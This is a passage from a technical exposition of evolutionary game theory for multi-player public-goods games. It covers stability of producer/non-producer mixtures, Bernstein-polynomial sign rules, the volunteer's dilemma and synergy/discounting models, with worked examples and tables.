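| x = 0.5 | two producers needed, c = 0.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| x = 0 | two needed, cost due only on success, c = 0.32 | yes | no | no | no |
| any x | linear game with r = n | yes | yes | no | no |
| x = 0.8 | two producers needed, c = 0.32 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x = 0 | two producers needed, c = 0.32 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

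If one producer is enough, d_0 = 0.68, so an individual gains by producing in a population where nobody else does. Once a few producers appear, the population moves to x = 0.43.

When two producers are needed, β changes from negative to positive at x = 0.2. All strategies have the same payoff at this frequency, so nobody gains by switching. But if chance raises the frequency to 0.21, producers have a higher payoff than non-producers and become still more frequent, and if chance lowers it to 0.19, they have a lower payoff and die out. Stability depends on payoffs at these nearby frequencies, whereas the equilibrium condition compares payoffs only at the equilibrium itself.

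With the cost raised to 0.5, β(x) becomes −2(x − 0.5)², which touches zero at 0.5 and is negative on both sides. Producers decline towards 0.5 from above and away from it below. The state is the limit of trajectories with both types present, and it is still not stable. (This needs a cost of exactly 0.5. At any higher cost there is no interior rest point, and at any lower one there are two.)

The fourth case changes the rule for costs. Peña and colleagues discuss games from economics in which producers pay only if the group reaches its threshold, as when a fundraiser returns all pledges after missing the target. With a threshold of two in groups of three, the gains are (0, 1−c, −c) and

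β(x) = 2(1−c)·x − (2−c)·x².

If nobody produces, a lone producer receives no benefit and bears no cost, so x = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. But β is positive just above 0, because two producers both gain when they meet, while a producer without a partner loses nothing. At c = 0.32 the population moves to x = 0.81. Growth is slow at first because near x = 0 the frequency increases at a rate proportional to x² instead of x. Going from 1 to 10 per cent takes about 70 units of time.

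In the linear game with r = n, every state is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because β is zero everywhere and a disturbed population stays where the disturbance left it. With two types, the two kinds of stability can differ only in this way. An interior ESS is never a strict Nash equilibrium, since every strategy earns the same against it.

### Two stable mixtures in one game

Bukowski and Miękisz constructed a game for groups of four with the gains

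d = (3/32, −13/96, 13/96, −3/32).

Averaging these over random groups gives

β(x) = −(x − 1/4)(x − 1/2)(x − 3/4).

The gradient changes from positive to negative at 1/4 and 3/4, and from negative to positive at 1/2. So 1/4 and 3/4 are interior ESSs, 1/2 is an unstable equilibrium, and neither endpoint is stable.

The gains look artificial, but they can come from an ordinary public good. As Peña and colleagues observe, any sequence of gains can. With a constant cost one adds c to each gain to obtain the marginal benefits and then sums them. At c = 0.2:

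| Producers in the group, j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit b(j) | 0 | 0.294 | 0.358 | 0.694 | 0.8 |
| Gain from one more producer, d_j | 0.094 | −0.135 | 0.135 | −0.094 | – |

The benefit never falls as producers are added, but the first and third producers add much more than the second and fourth, so the benefit function is not concave, convex or sigmoid. A good with two uses that need different amounts could have a benefit function of this shape.

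A population that starts with a fraction x = 0.45 of producers ends at x = 1/4, and one that starts at x = 0.55 ends at x = 3/4. The mean payoff is 0.185 at x = 1/4 and 0.485 at x = 3/4, although Φ is equally high at both. Selection does not move the population from the state with the lower payoff to the one with the higher payoff, because Φ dips by about 0.001 between them.

The sign of β determines the invasion barriers. Suppose everyone produces with probability 1/4 and a share ε of individuals switches to always producing. The frequency of production is then 1/4 + 3ε/4, and β is negative between 1/4 and 1/2, so the mutants' share shrinks unless it exceeds one third. Mutants that produce with probability 3/4 need a share of more than half to spread. Both barriers are high, but the payoff differences are small, so a small deviation from x = 1/4 takes about 30 units of time to halve.

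This cannot happen in pairwise games, because their gradient crosses zero at most once. The Bishop–Cannings theorem of 1976 is a more general result for pairwise games with any number of strategies. If one strategy is an ESS, no other ESS can be made up only of pure strategies that do as well against it as it does against itself. An interior ESS is therefore the only ESS, and every population that contains all the types moves towards it.

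The theorem fails as soon as groups have three members. In the game with a threshold of two and a cost of 0.32, both x = 0 and x = 0.8 are ESSs, although producing and not producing do equally well against 0.8. In groups of three, two ESSs can still not both be mixtures of producing and not producing, because a quadratic changes from + to − only once. From groups of four upwards even this fails, as the example shows. (The limits on the number of ESSs that Broom and Rychtář print are too low: in groups of three they allow no interior ESS beside a pure one, which the threshold game has.)

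An interior ESS in a group game therefore guarantees only local stability. The population returns to it after small disturbances, but from more distant states the outcome depends on the starting point.

### When members of a group take different roles

All the equilibria so far are symmetric, meaning that every individual follows the same strategy. A single group of n individuals who can tell each other apart has further equilibria, in which exactly k of them produce. This is a Nash equilibrium if

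d_(k−1) ≥ 0 and d_k ≤ 0,

so that no producer gains by stopping and no non-producer gains by starting. With a threshold of two in groups of three, any two members can be the producers. The group then always reaches its threshold, and at c = 0.32 the mean payoff is 0.79. In a population at the symmetric ESS, x = 0.8, random groups succeed 90 per cent of the time and the mean payoff is 0.64. Some groups have too few producers, and others have three where two would do. The four-player game has two sets of such equilibria, with exactly one producer or exactly three.

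Selection on the two types cannot bring a well-mixed population to these arrangements, because they require a particular individual not to produce. When individuals meet at random and nothing distinguishes them, no rule can pick out that individual, so each can only choose a probability of producing. Hofbauer and Sigmund therefore consider only symmetric equilibria when players are interchangeable.

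A visible difference between individuals changes the result. In pairs where one producer is enough, again with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.32, the only ESS without roles is x = 0.68, and neither individual produces in 10 per cent of pairs. If one member of each pair is older and strategies can depend on this role, "produce if you are the older one" is an ESS, and every pair has a producer. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in pairwise games with roles, every ESS corresponds to a strict equilibrium between the roles, so mixing is no longer evolutionarily stable. Before predicting a mixture, a modeller therefore has to ask whether the cells or animals have a cue to their role, such as age or position.

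### Three or more strategies

With three strategies an asymptotically stable state need not be an ESS. Broom and Rychtář show this with a pairwise game that they take from Hofbauer and Sigmund:

| Payoff to | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Here A does better than B against B, B does better than C against C, and C does better than A against A, as in rock–scissors–paper. The three strategies have the same payoff, 2/19, when the frequencies of A, B and C are 5/19, 8/19 and 6/19. In a population of pure types this state is asymptotically stable. The population spirals into it, with each turn taking about 7.7 units of time, and its distance from the state halves every 13 units.

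The mixed strategy with the same proportions is not an ESS. If residents play A, B and C with probabilities 5/19, 8/19 and 6/19, a mutant that swaps the probabilities of A and B can invade. The mutant earns the same as a resident against residents, but 9/361 more than a resident against other mutants. When mutants make up a share ε of the population, their advantage is therefore 9ε/361. This is positive for any ε > 0, and the mutant replaces the resident completely.

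The two results differ because a mixed strategist's proportions are fixed, while those of a mixed population can change. If a population of pure types is displaced to 8/19, 5/19 and 6/19, type C earns much more than the others and spreads at a rate of 9/19, while A and B decline. This moves the population to a different displacement, against which the original state does well, and over a full cycle the population gets closer to that state. With two types, the frequency can only be too high or too low, and mutants and pure types move it along the same line.

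Games with three or more strategies may also lack the function Φ, which every two-strategy game has. In rock–scissors–paper games, for example, the population can cycle, which would be impossible if Φ increased along every trajectory. When all members of a group receive the same payoff, mean payoff takes the place of Φ, and Bukowski and Miękisz proved that the equivalence then holds for any number of strategies.

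With two types, a single invasion barrier protects an ESS against all mutants. For instance, the barrier against mutants that always produce also works against all others that produce more often than the resident. This can fail in larger groups with a third strategy. Milchtaich constructed a game for groups of four with three strategies in which one strategy withstands every mutant that is sufficiently rare, but the required rarity depends on the mutant and can be arbitrarily extreme, so no single barrier works against them all. The example refutes a theorem published in 1990, according to which every ESS in games of this kind has a common barrier. Bukowski and Miękisz include the common barrier in their definition of an ESS, while other authors do not. The two definitions are equivalent for producers and non-producers but can differ when there is a third strategy.

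Taylor and Jonker (1978) gave an example of a stable equilibrium that is not an ESS, and Hofbauer et al. (1979) suggested that asymptotically stable states might sometimes be the better ones to study. The ESS is the relevant test for organisms whose mutants can inherit a probability of each behaviour, whereas asymptotic stability is relevant when each individual has one fixed behaviour.

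## Counting stable states from the gains of a single switch

With only producers and non-producers, a mixture is an ESS exactly where β changes from positive to negative. In groups of six or more, no general formula gives the frequencies at which β is zero, but counting the sign changes of β is much easier than locating them. A modeller can usually write down the n gains from producing, d_0, d_1, …, d_(n−1), from the game, and their signs alone often determine the number of stable states.

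### The gradient in Bernstein form

Written out in full, the gradient of selection is

β(x) = Σ (n−1)! / (i! (n−1−i)!) · x^i · (1−x)^(n−1−i) · d_i, for i = 0 to n−1.

Mathematicians call this the Bernstein form of a polynomial, and the d_i its Bernstein coefficients. Sergei Bernstein used such sums in 1912 to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Engineers later used them to draw curves on computers, because the shape of the curve largely follows the sequence of coefficients.

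The same is true of β. As x grows from 0 to 1, the weight in the average shifts from the start of the list of gains to its end, so β is a smoothed version of the list. Smoothing can remove sign changes but cannot add any. Peña and colleagues make this precise using three properties of Bernstein polynomials, which concern the ends, roots and slope of β.

When x = 0 all of an individual's companions are non-producers, so β(0) = d_0, and when x = 1 they all produce, so β(1) = d_(n−1). If d_0 is zero, the first non-zero gain, d_l, determines the sign of β near x = 0. The later terms contain higher powers of x, so for small x, β(x) is approximately x^l · d_l times a positive constant. This is why producers spread from x = 0 in the earlier game with gains (0, 1−c, −c). The last non-zero gain determines the sign of β near x = 1 in the same way.

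The number of roots of β between 0 and 1 equals the number of sign changes in the list of gains, or is smaller by an even number. Sign changes are counted after removing any zeros from the list, and a root where β touches zero without crossing it counts at least twice.

The slope of β is again a polynomial in Bernstein form:

β′(x) = (n−1) · Σ (n−2)! / (i! (n−2−i)!) · x^i · (1−x)^(n−2−i) · (d_(i+1) − d_i), for i = 0 to n−2.

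A slightly higher x makes each of the n−1 companions more likely to produce. If one of them switches to producing while i of the remaining n−2 produce, the gain changes from d_i to d_(i+1). The slope of β is the sum of the expected changes over all companions. The signs of the differences between neighbouring gains therefore limit the number of peaks and troughs of β, just as the signs of the gains limit the number of its roots. β rises with x if the gains rise with i, and falls if they fall.

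### Descartes' rule of signs

The statement about roots comes from a rule that René Descartes published in 1637. For an ordinary polynomial, the number of positive roots equals the number of sign changes among the coefficients or is smaller by an even number. The rule applies here to the polynomial Q(y) that Duong and colleagues used, where y = x/(1−x) and the positive roots correspond to the interior rest points. The coefficient of y^i in Q(y) is d_i times a positive number, so the coefficients have the same signs as the gains.

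The number of sign changes among the coefficients and the number of roots always differ by an even number. For small y, Q has the sign of its first non-zero coefficient, and for large y it has the sign of its last. Both numbers are even if these two signs agree, since Q then starts and ends on the same side of zero, and odd if they differ.

It remains to show that Q cannot have more roots than sign changes. We choose a place where the coefficients change sign, divide Q by y^q with q between the exponents on either side, and differentiate. This multiplies each term by its exponent minus q, which is negative for terms before that place and positive for terms after it. The signs before that place flip, so this sign change disappears and the others remain. A function's derivative has a root between any two roots of the function, so Q has at most one more root than the new function. Doing this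 once for every sign change leaves a function whose terms all have the same sign, which has no positive root.

### Reading off the possible cases

To analyse a game, write down the gains in order and cross out any zeros. The state x = 0 is stable if the first remaining gain is negative, and x = 1 is stable if the last one is positive. Then count the sign changes. With at most two, the possibilities are few enough to list:

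| Signs of the gains, in order | Extreme value of β between 0 and 1 | x = 0 | Interior rest points | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | not needed | stable | none | unstable |
| + | not needed | unstable | none | stable |
| − + | not needed | stable | one, unstable | stable |
| + − | not needed | unstable | one, stable | unstable |
| − + − | maximum below 0 | stable | none | unstable |
| − + − | maximum equal to 0 | stable | one, unstable | unstable |
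| − + − | maximum above 0 | stable | two, the upper one stable | unstable |
| + − + | minimum above 0 | unstable | none | stable |
| + − + | minimum equal to 0 | unstable | one, unstable | stable |
| + − + | minimum below 0 | unstable | two, the lower one stable | stable |

For instance, at a cost of 0.1 the concave benefit tabulated earlier for groups of five gives gains of 0.37, 0.20, 0.05, −0.04 and −0.08. The gains change sign once, from + to −, so both ends are unstable and there is exactly one stable mixture. This follows without solving β = 0, which here is a polynomial equation of degree four.

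One sign change always gives exactly one interior rest point, because the number of roots can be less than the number of sign changes only by an even number. The first four rows of the table are also the four outcomes of pairwise games. Two sign changes give either two roots or none (a point where β touches zero counts as two), and we can't tell which from the signs alone.

The rule also limits the number of stable mixtures when the list has more than two sign changes. As x rises, β changes alternately from + to − and from − to +, and only the changes from + to − are stable mixtures. If the list has S sign changes and S is even, there are at most S/2 stable mixtures. If S is odd, there are at most (S−1)/2 when the first sign is negative, and between one and (S+1)/2 when it is positive.

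### A game with three players

The smallest game in which the signs are not enough has groups of three and gains

d = (−1, a, −1), with a > 0.

An individual gains a by producing if exactly one of its two companions produces, and loses 1 otherwise. The list has two sign changes for every positive a, and both ends have a negative sign, so x = 0 is stable and x = 1 is not. Averaging the gains gives

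β(x) = −(1−x)² + 2a·x(1−x) − x² = 2(1+a)·x(1−x) − 1.

The differences between neighbouring gains are a + 1 and −(a + 1), so the slope is β′(x) = 2(a+1)(1−2x). It is zero only at x = 1/2, where β reaches its maximum of (a−1)/2. Interior rest points therefore exist only from a = 1 upwards, and they are at

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)·√((a−1)/(a+1)).

| Gain a | Maximum of β | Unstable interior rest point | Stable interior rest point |
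|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | none | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.952 |

The boundary is at a = 1 because exactly one of two companions produces with probability 2x(1−x), which is never more than one half. Even in the most favourable population, where x = 1/2, an individual who switches to producing gains a with probability one half and otherwise loses 1. If a is between 0 and 1, producing can be advantageous in a particular group but never on average.

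This is the earlier threshold game, rescaled. Dividing that game's gains, (−c, 1−c, −c), by c gives (−1, a, −1) with a = 1/c − 1. This changes the speed of the dynamics but not the rest points. The cost of 0.32 used there corresponds to a = 2.125, and the cost of 0.5 corresponds to the boundary case a = 1.

The stable mixture is still more than half producers just before it disappears at the boundary, so a small fall in *a* can leave the population with no producers. Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006), in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, describe this kind of change in a three-player threshold game as a "catastrophic event" at the edge of the region where the two types coexist.

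Gokhale and Traulsen noted that a game can have the maximum of n − 1 interior rest points only if its gains alternate in sign, but that alternating signs do not guarantee that many. For example, the gains in the three-player game with a below 1 alternate in sign, but the game has no interior rest point.

Reversing all three signs turns β into −β, so the rest points stay where they are, but the stable ones become unstable and vice versa. *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) analyses a game that can have this pattern. Each member of a group plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other member, and the cooperators also share a fixed reward equally. Suppose that in groups of three a cooperator earns 2 from a cooperating partner and 0 from a defecting one, a defector earns 2.3 and 1 respectively, and the reward is 2.1. The gains from cooperating are then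 0.1, −0.25 and 0.1 with zero, one and two cooperating partners.

A lone cooperator does well because it takes the whole reward. With one other cooperator, half the reward doesn't make up for the loss from cooperating. With two others the share is smaller, but so is the loss, because a defector earns only 0.3 more than a cooperator from each cooperating partner. The population has a stable mixture where the fraction of cooperators, x, is 0.17 and an unstable one at 0.83. A few cooperators can always invade, but they take over completely only if they start above 83 per cent.

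### Gains that rise and then fall

The maximum of β is easy to find if the gains first rise and then fall along the list. The differences between neighbouring gains then change sign once, so β′ has exactly one root, x̂, where β peaks. The gains always follow this pattern when the benefit is S-shaped and the cost is constant.

If β(x̂) is negative, there are no interior rest points and producers die out. If it is zero, x̂ is an unstable rest point and producers die out from any frequency below it, while from above the population approaches x̂ itself. If β(x̂) is positive, the outcome depends on the first and last gains:

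- If both are negative, β has an unstable root below x̂ and a stable one above it, and x = 0 is also stable.
- If d_0 is negative and d_(n−1) is not, there is one unstable mixture, and both ends are stable.
- If d_(n−1) is negative and d_0 is not, there is one stable mixture, and neither end is stable.
- If neither is negative, producers take over from any starting frequency above zero.

If d_0 or d_(n−1) is exactly zero, it counts as positive here, because the nearest gain in the sequence that differs from it is higher.

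The game for groups of six that earlier had no solution by formula now takes two steps. With a threshold of three producers, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, the gains are −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. They have a single peak, and β(x) = 10·x²(1−x)³ − 0.2 is largest at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.1456. Since this is positive and both end gains are negative, the game has one stable mixture, above 0.4, and one unstable one, below it. (The computer had put them at 0.631 and 0.196.)

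The cost need not be constant. Peña and colleagues apply the method to a repeated game that Van Segbroeck and colleagues had analysed in 2012 with a longer argument. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue as long as at least a given number of the group contributed in the round before, while defectors never contribute. Take groups of three in which reciprocators continue if there were at least two contributors, a contribution costs 1 and each member receives 2/3 from it. If T more rounds follow the first on average, the gains from being a reciprocator are

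d_0 = −1/3, d_1 = (T−1)/3, d_2 = −(T+1)/3.

A reciprocator among defectors loses 1/3 in the first round and then stops. With one reciprocating companion, its contribution keeps cooperation going for T more rounds. With two such companions cooperation continues anyway, so it loses 1/3 in every round. The average is

β(x) = (−1 + 2T·x − 3T·x²)/3,

which peaks at x = 1/3 whatever the value of T. The gains have two sign changes as soon as T exceeds 1, but the peak reaches zero only at T = 3. At T = 4 the interior rest points are 1/6 and 1/2, so reciprocators persist if they make up more than a sixth of the population at the start, and they end up as half of it.

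### Where the signs stop helping

The signs of the gains don't show where the rest points are. In the three-player game, a = 2 and a = 10 produce the same sequence of signs, but producers need a starting frequency above 21 per cent to persist in one case and above 5 per cent in the other. A biologist who wants to know whether a particular population will keep its producers still has to calculate the rest points.

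The signs of the gains do not always determine even the number of stable states. When the gains change sign twice, the number also depends on the maximum or minimum of β, which depends on the sizes of the gains and how they are arranged. For instance, gains of (−1, −1, a, −1, −1) in groups of five produce two interior rest points only if a is above 5/3, whereas gains of (−1, a, −1) in groups of three need only a above 1.

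With three sign changes, several extreme values may matter. If the first sign is positive, both ends are unstable and there are either one or two stable mixtures. The two games for groups of four in the last section, which both have the signs + − + −, illustrate these two possibilities. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are much harder to classify. Most published models of collective action avoid this difficulty because their gains have at most two sign changes.

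### Different benefits for the two types

A model that Hauert, Michor, Nowak and Doebeli published in 2006 shows how much the count can simplify a problem. In the linear game every producer adds the same amount to the benefit. Here each further producer adds u times as much as the one before if the recipient is a producer, and v times as much if it is a non-producer. A producer in a group with j producers receives

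(r·c/n) · (1 + u + … + u^(j−1)) − c,

and a non-producer receives (r·c/n) · (1 + v + … + v^(j−1)), or nothing if j = 0. The four theorists could solve the game only for u = v. They stated that in general it could have up to n − 1 interior rest points.

In fact it never has more than two, whatever the group size. The difference between neighbouring gains is

d_(i+1) − d_i = (r·c/n) · (u^(i+1) − v^i),

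which is positive exactly when u > (v/u)^i. As i increases, (v/u)^i only rises, only falls or stays the same, so it passes the fixed value u at most once. The gains therefore have at most one peak or one trough, and such a list changes sign at most twice.

For example, let n = 5, u = 1.5, v = 2, r·c/n = 1 and c = 1.2. The gains are −0.2, 0.3, 0.55, −0.075 and −3.0125. The game has an unstable mixture at x ≈ 0.11 and a stable one at x ≈ 0.53. The general bound allows up to four interior rest points.

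Cuesta and colleagues wrote in 2007 that a straightforward analysis proves the limit of two, but they did not include it. Peña and colleagues call the statement a conjecture and supply the argument above. The 2007 statement also covers a version in which non-producers compete with one another, but the argument above does not.

Archetti uses the same approach for tumours in which cancer cells and supporting tissue cells exchange growth factors. In these tumours, the benefit to one type rises with the frequency of the other, so the two benefit functions slope in opposite directions, but the signs of the gains still limit the number of rest points.

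### Who found the method

Motro proved in 1991 that a concave or convex benefit allows at most one interior rest point when the cost is constant. Broom, Cannings and Vickers gave the rule for the two end states in 1997, as Peña and colleagues acknowledge, and knew that interior rest points alternate between stable and unstable if β crosses zero at each of them. In 2006 Bach and colleagues found conditions on the benefit under which two interior rest points exist below a critical cost and none above it. Motro also showed that rising gains make β rise, and Bach and colleagues showed that concave gains make β concave. Both facts were already standard in the theory of Bernstein polynomials, but apparently neither Motro nor Bach and colleagues knew this.

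In a 2007 working paper, Cuesta and colleagues identified the payoff difference as a Bernstein polynomial and noted that sign changes in its coefficients limit the number of its zeros. They mentioned this only in a short passage near the end and solved their own game by other means. Gokhale and Traulsen stated the same limit in 2010 without Bernstein polynomials, and added that a single sign change guarantees one interior rest point.

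Archetti (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory of growth factor production*, applied the properties of Bernstein polynomials to S-shaped benefits in a model of cancer cells and found five types of dynamics. The paper does not cite the work by Motro, Cuesta and colleagues, or Gokhale and Traulsen, or the 2006 paper by Bach and colleagues. Peña and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2013, and it appeared online that December. It covers arbitrary gains, including lists of gains that contain zeros and points where β touches zero without crossing it.

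Each side dismisses the other's contribution in nearly the same words. Peña and colleagues say the S-shaped case only requires inserting the gains into their general result, and they remark that Archetti has published "the results of this exercise". In his 2018 review, Archetti credits his own cancer papers with introducing the approach for S-shaped benefits. He uses the same phrase about the concave and convex cases in Peña and colleagues' paper, and says the paper also "replicated" his S-shaped case.

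Archetti was the first to publish the S-shaped case, and Peña and colleagues were the first to publish the general classification. The idea of using Bernstein polynomials in these games is older and goes back at least to Cuesta and colleagues, whom Archetti does not cite in either paper.

Peña and colleagues object that the 2013 paper ignores most cases in which a gain is exactly zero, and that its definition of an S-shape is too loose, since even a straight line satisfies it and then β has no single peak. They say both flaws are easy to repair. The 2018 review includes the cases with zeros but misclassifies some of them. For example, marginal benefits of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and a cost of 1/3 give the gains (0, 1/6, −1/6). The review lists x = 0 as stable, but β(x) = x/3 − x²/2 is positive for small x, so a small initial share of producers grows to two thirds of the population.

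## Diminishing and increasing returns

The gains from producing fall along the list if returns diminish and rise if returns increase. Either way the gains change sign at most once, so there is at most one interior rest point. The cost and the first and last marginal benefits then determine the outcome:

| Benefit | Cost | x = 0 | Interior rest point | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | c ≥ Δb_0 | stable | none | unstable |
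| Concave | Δb_(n−1) < c < Δb_0 | unstable | one, stable | unstable |
| Concave | c ≤ Δb_(n−1) | unstable | none | stable |
| Convex | c ≥ Δb_(n−1) | stable | none | unstable |
| Convex | Δb_0 < c < Δb_(n−1) | stable | one, unstable | stable |
| Convex | c ≤ Δb_0 | unstable | none | stable |

Motro (1991) derived conditions of this kind in *Co-operation and defection* for a flock of birds whose food lies in rich but rare patches. Each bird can help to search, which takes effort and carries risks, or wait for others to find a patch. Peña and colleagues recovered Motro's results from the signs of the gains, and Archetti lists the ranges with their boundary cases. The table excludes the linear game, in which all marginal benefits are equal.

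For the concave benefit tabulated earlier for groups of five, the marginal benefit falls from 0.47 to 0.02. Producers and non-producers therefore coexist at any cost between these two values, and at a cost of 0.1 the stable mixture has 69 per cent producers. The convex benefit in that table has the same marginal benefits in reverse order. This replaces M(x) by M(1−x), so the rest point at the same cost moves to 31 per cent producers and becomes unstable.

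In both games the largest possible benefit is 1, so the five marginal benefits average 0.2. With a linear good of the same total benefit, producers take over if the cost c is below 0.2 and disappear if it is above. With diminishing returns, the stable fraction of producers instead falls gradually from 1 to 0 as c rises from 0.02 to 0.47. With increasing returns, the starting frequency that producers need to take over rises over the same range of costs.

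### The volunteer's dilemma

The most extreme form of diminishing returns is a good that a single producer can supply in full. Diekmann (1985) introduced the game with this kind of good in *Volunteer's Dilemma* to study situations in which everyone would like somebody else to act, and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described in 1968. Archetti (2009) applied it to animals that see a predator approach in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*. One alarm call protects the whole group, but the caller takes a risk.

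Let the benefit be 1 if anyone produces and 0 otherwise. The gains are then 1 − c if nobody else produces and −c in every other case, so the rest point found earlier is a stable mixture:

x* = 1 − c^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that a group has no producer at all is (1−x*)^n = c^(n/(n−1)). At a cost of 0.2 this gives:

| Group size n | Producers at the stable mixture, x* | Mean number of producers per group | Chance that nobody produces |
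|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

Individuals produce so much less often in larger groups that these groups fail more often. The mean number of producers per group hardly changes with group size, but producers are spread less evenly across groups. In very large groups, the chance of failure approaches c.

At the mixed equilibrium, a producer always receives 1 − c and a non-producer earns the same on average, so the mean payoff is 0.8 in groups of any size. Larger groups fail more often, but a smaller share of their members pays the cost. Diekmann found that this equilibrium yields very low payoffs, and nobody earns more on average than they could secure by always producing.

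In Archetti's version, a group without a volunteer suffers damage of size a, and c/a replaces c in the formulas. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* suggests that increasing this damage is a practical way to get the good produced more often. In groups of five with c = 0.2, doubling the damage from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of failure from 0.13 to 0.06. However, each player's mean payoff remains 1 − c, because the greater damage from each failure offsets the lower chance of failure.

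Peña and colleagues show that there is a single stable mixture for any positive costs, even if these depend on the number of producers, provided that a lone producer gains. For example, two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift can share the shovelling, so each has a cost of c/2 if both work. At c = 0.2, the fraction who shovel is then 0.89, compared with 0.80 if the cost is constant. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, call a game a multi-player snowdrift game if the gains change once from positive to negative, and a multi-player stag hunt if they change once from negative to positive.

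All this assumes that nobody can tell in advance who will produce. Motro also considered defectors that others can recognise. In one class of models they always invade a mixture, while in another the mixture can sometimes resist them. In the volunteer's dilemma, being recognised can benefit a defector. If one member of a group of five is known never to produce, and the other four play the equilibrium for a group of four, the probability that nobody produces is 0.12. The known non-producer's expected payoff is then 0.88, and the others' is 0.80.

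It is less clear how often this game occurs in nature. Archetti's list of candidates includes alarm calls, enzymes that yeast cells and viruses share, and the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, in which some starving cells die to form a stalk that carries the others as spores. In most of these cases a single producer is unlikely to be enough, so the game with one volunteer is a limiting case. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) argues that a model of the amoeba should instead cap the number of spore cells at the top of the stalk. With such a cap, larger groups need more producers, and the frequency of producers at the stable mixture also rises with group size.

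### Why producers persist although non-producers earn more

Within any group, a non-producer earns c more than a producer, but the volunteer's dilemma shows that producers need not decline in the population. With groups of five and c = 0.2, the stable share of producers is 33 per cent, so producers increase in a population where they make up 20 per cent.

| Producers in the group | Payoff of a producer | Payoff of a non-producer | Share of all producers in such groups | Share of all non-producers in such groups |
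|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.8 | – | 0.002 | – |

Non-producers earn more than producers in every group that has both types. But 41 per cent of non-producers are in groups without producers and earn nothing, which brings their mean payoff down to 0.59. Producers earn 0.8 on average, so they become more common.

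Hauert and McAvoy call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when averaged over the groups. They attribute the reversal to the payoffs in uniform groups, where producers make up their losses if everyone produces and non-producers lose out if no one does. In the volunteer's dilemma, only the second effect contributes, because each producer in a group of five producers earns no more than a lone producer.

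Producers do not have to meet one another more often than by chance, since the extra producer in a producer's group is the producer itself. The gain from producing compares a group with i producers to one with i + 1, while a comparison within a group is between two members who face the same number of producers. If the gain is positive, an individual that stops producing lowers its own payoff and harms the others more, which Hauert and McAvoy describe as spite.

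Biologists call an act strongly altruistic if it lowers the actor's own payoff, and weakly altruistic if the actor gains but its companions gain more. Producing is weakly altruistic on average when the frequency of producers is below x*, and strongly altruistic when it is above x*.

### When everyone must produce

The mirror image of the volunteer's dilemma is a good that a group obtains only if all its members produce. The gains are −c unless all n − 1 companions produce, and 1 − c if they do. Hence M(x) = x^(n−1), and the interior rest point is at

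x = c^(1/(n−1)).

When members receive a benefit of 1 only if everyone in the group produces, the interior equilibrium is unstable. At a cost of c = 0.2, the equilibrium frequency of producers is 0.20 in pairs, 0.67 in groups of five and 0.92 in groups of 20. Producers in groups of 20 need to start above 92 per cent because at lower frequencies too few groups consist entirely of producers for the benefit to offset the cost. Above that frequency, producers take over completely and everyone earns 0.8.

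As in the volunteer's dilemma, the cost need not be constant. Peña and colleagues find the same pattern, with all producers and all non-producers both stable and one unstable mixture between them, for any positive costs as long as producing benefits the last producer needed. If the group needs more than one producer but fewer than n, the gains from producing change sign twice. The next section covers those games.

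### Synergy and discounting

Between these extremes lies a family of games that Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, solved for groups of any size. In this simplest case of the model described earlier, each further producer adds w times as much as the one before for both types:

b(j) = (r·c/n) · (1 + w + w² + … + w^(j−1)).

Values of w below 1 mean discounting and values above 1 mean synergy. At w = 1 the game is linear.

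The marginal benefits are Δb_i = (r·c/n)·w^i. Averaging them over random groups means averaging w^i, and the binomial theorem reduces the sum to a single power:

M(x) = (r·c/n) · (1 − x + w·x)^(n−1) = (r·c/n) · (1 + (w−1)x)^(n−1).

Setting M(x) = c and taking a root gives

x* = ((n/r)^(1/(n−1)) − 1) / (w − 1).

The producer frequency at which both types earn the same payoff is a rest point only if it lies between 0 and 1, which depends on how r and r·w^(n−1) compare with n. A lone producer gains from producing if r exceeds n, and the last of n producers gains if r·w^(n−1) exceeds n.

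| r | r·w^(n−1) | Outcome | Example for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below n | below n | producers disappear | r = 3, w = 1 |
| above n | below n | stable mixture | r = 8, w = 0.5: x* = 0.22 |
| above n | above n | producers take over | r = 8, w = 1 |
| below n | above n | all producers or none | r = 3, w = 1.5: x* = 0.27 |

The first and last examples differ only in w. In the linear game with n = 5 and r = 3, producers fall from 90 per cent of the population to almost nothing. If each further producer instead adds 50 per cent more than the one before, producers take over from any starting share above 27 per cent.

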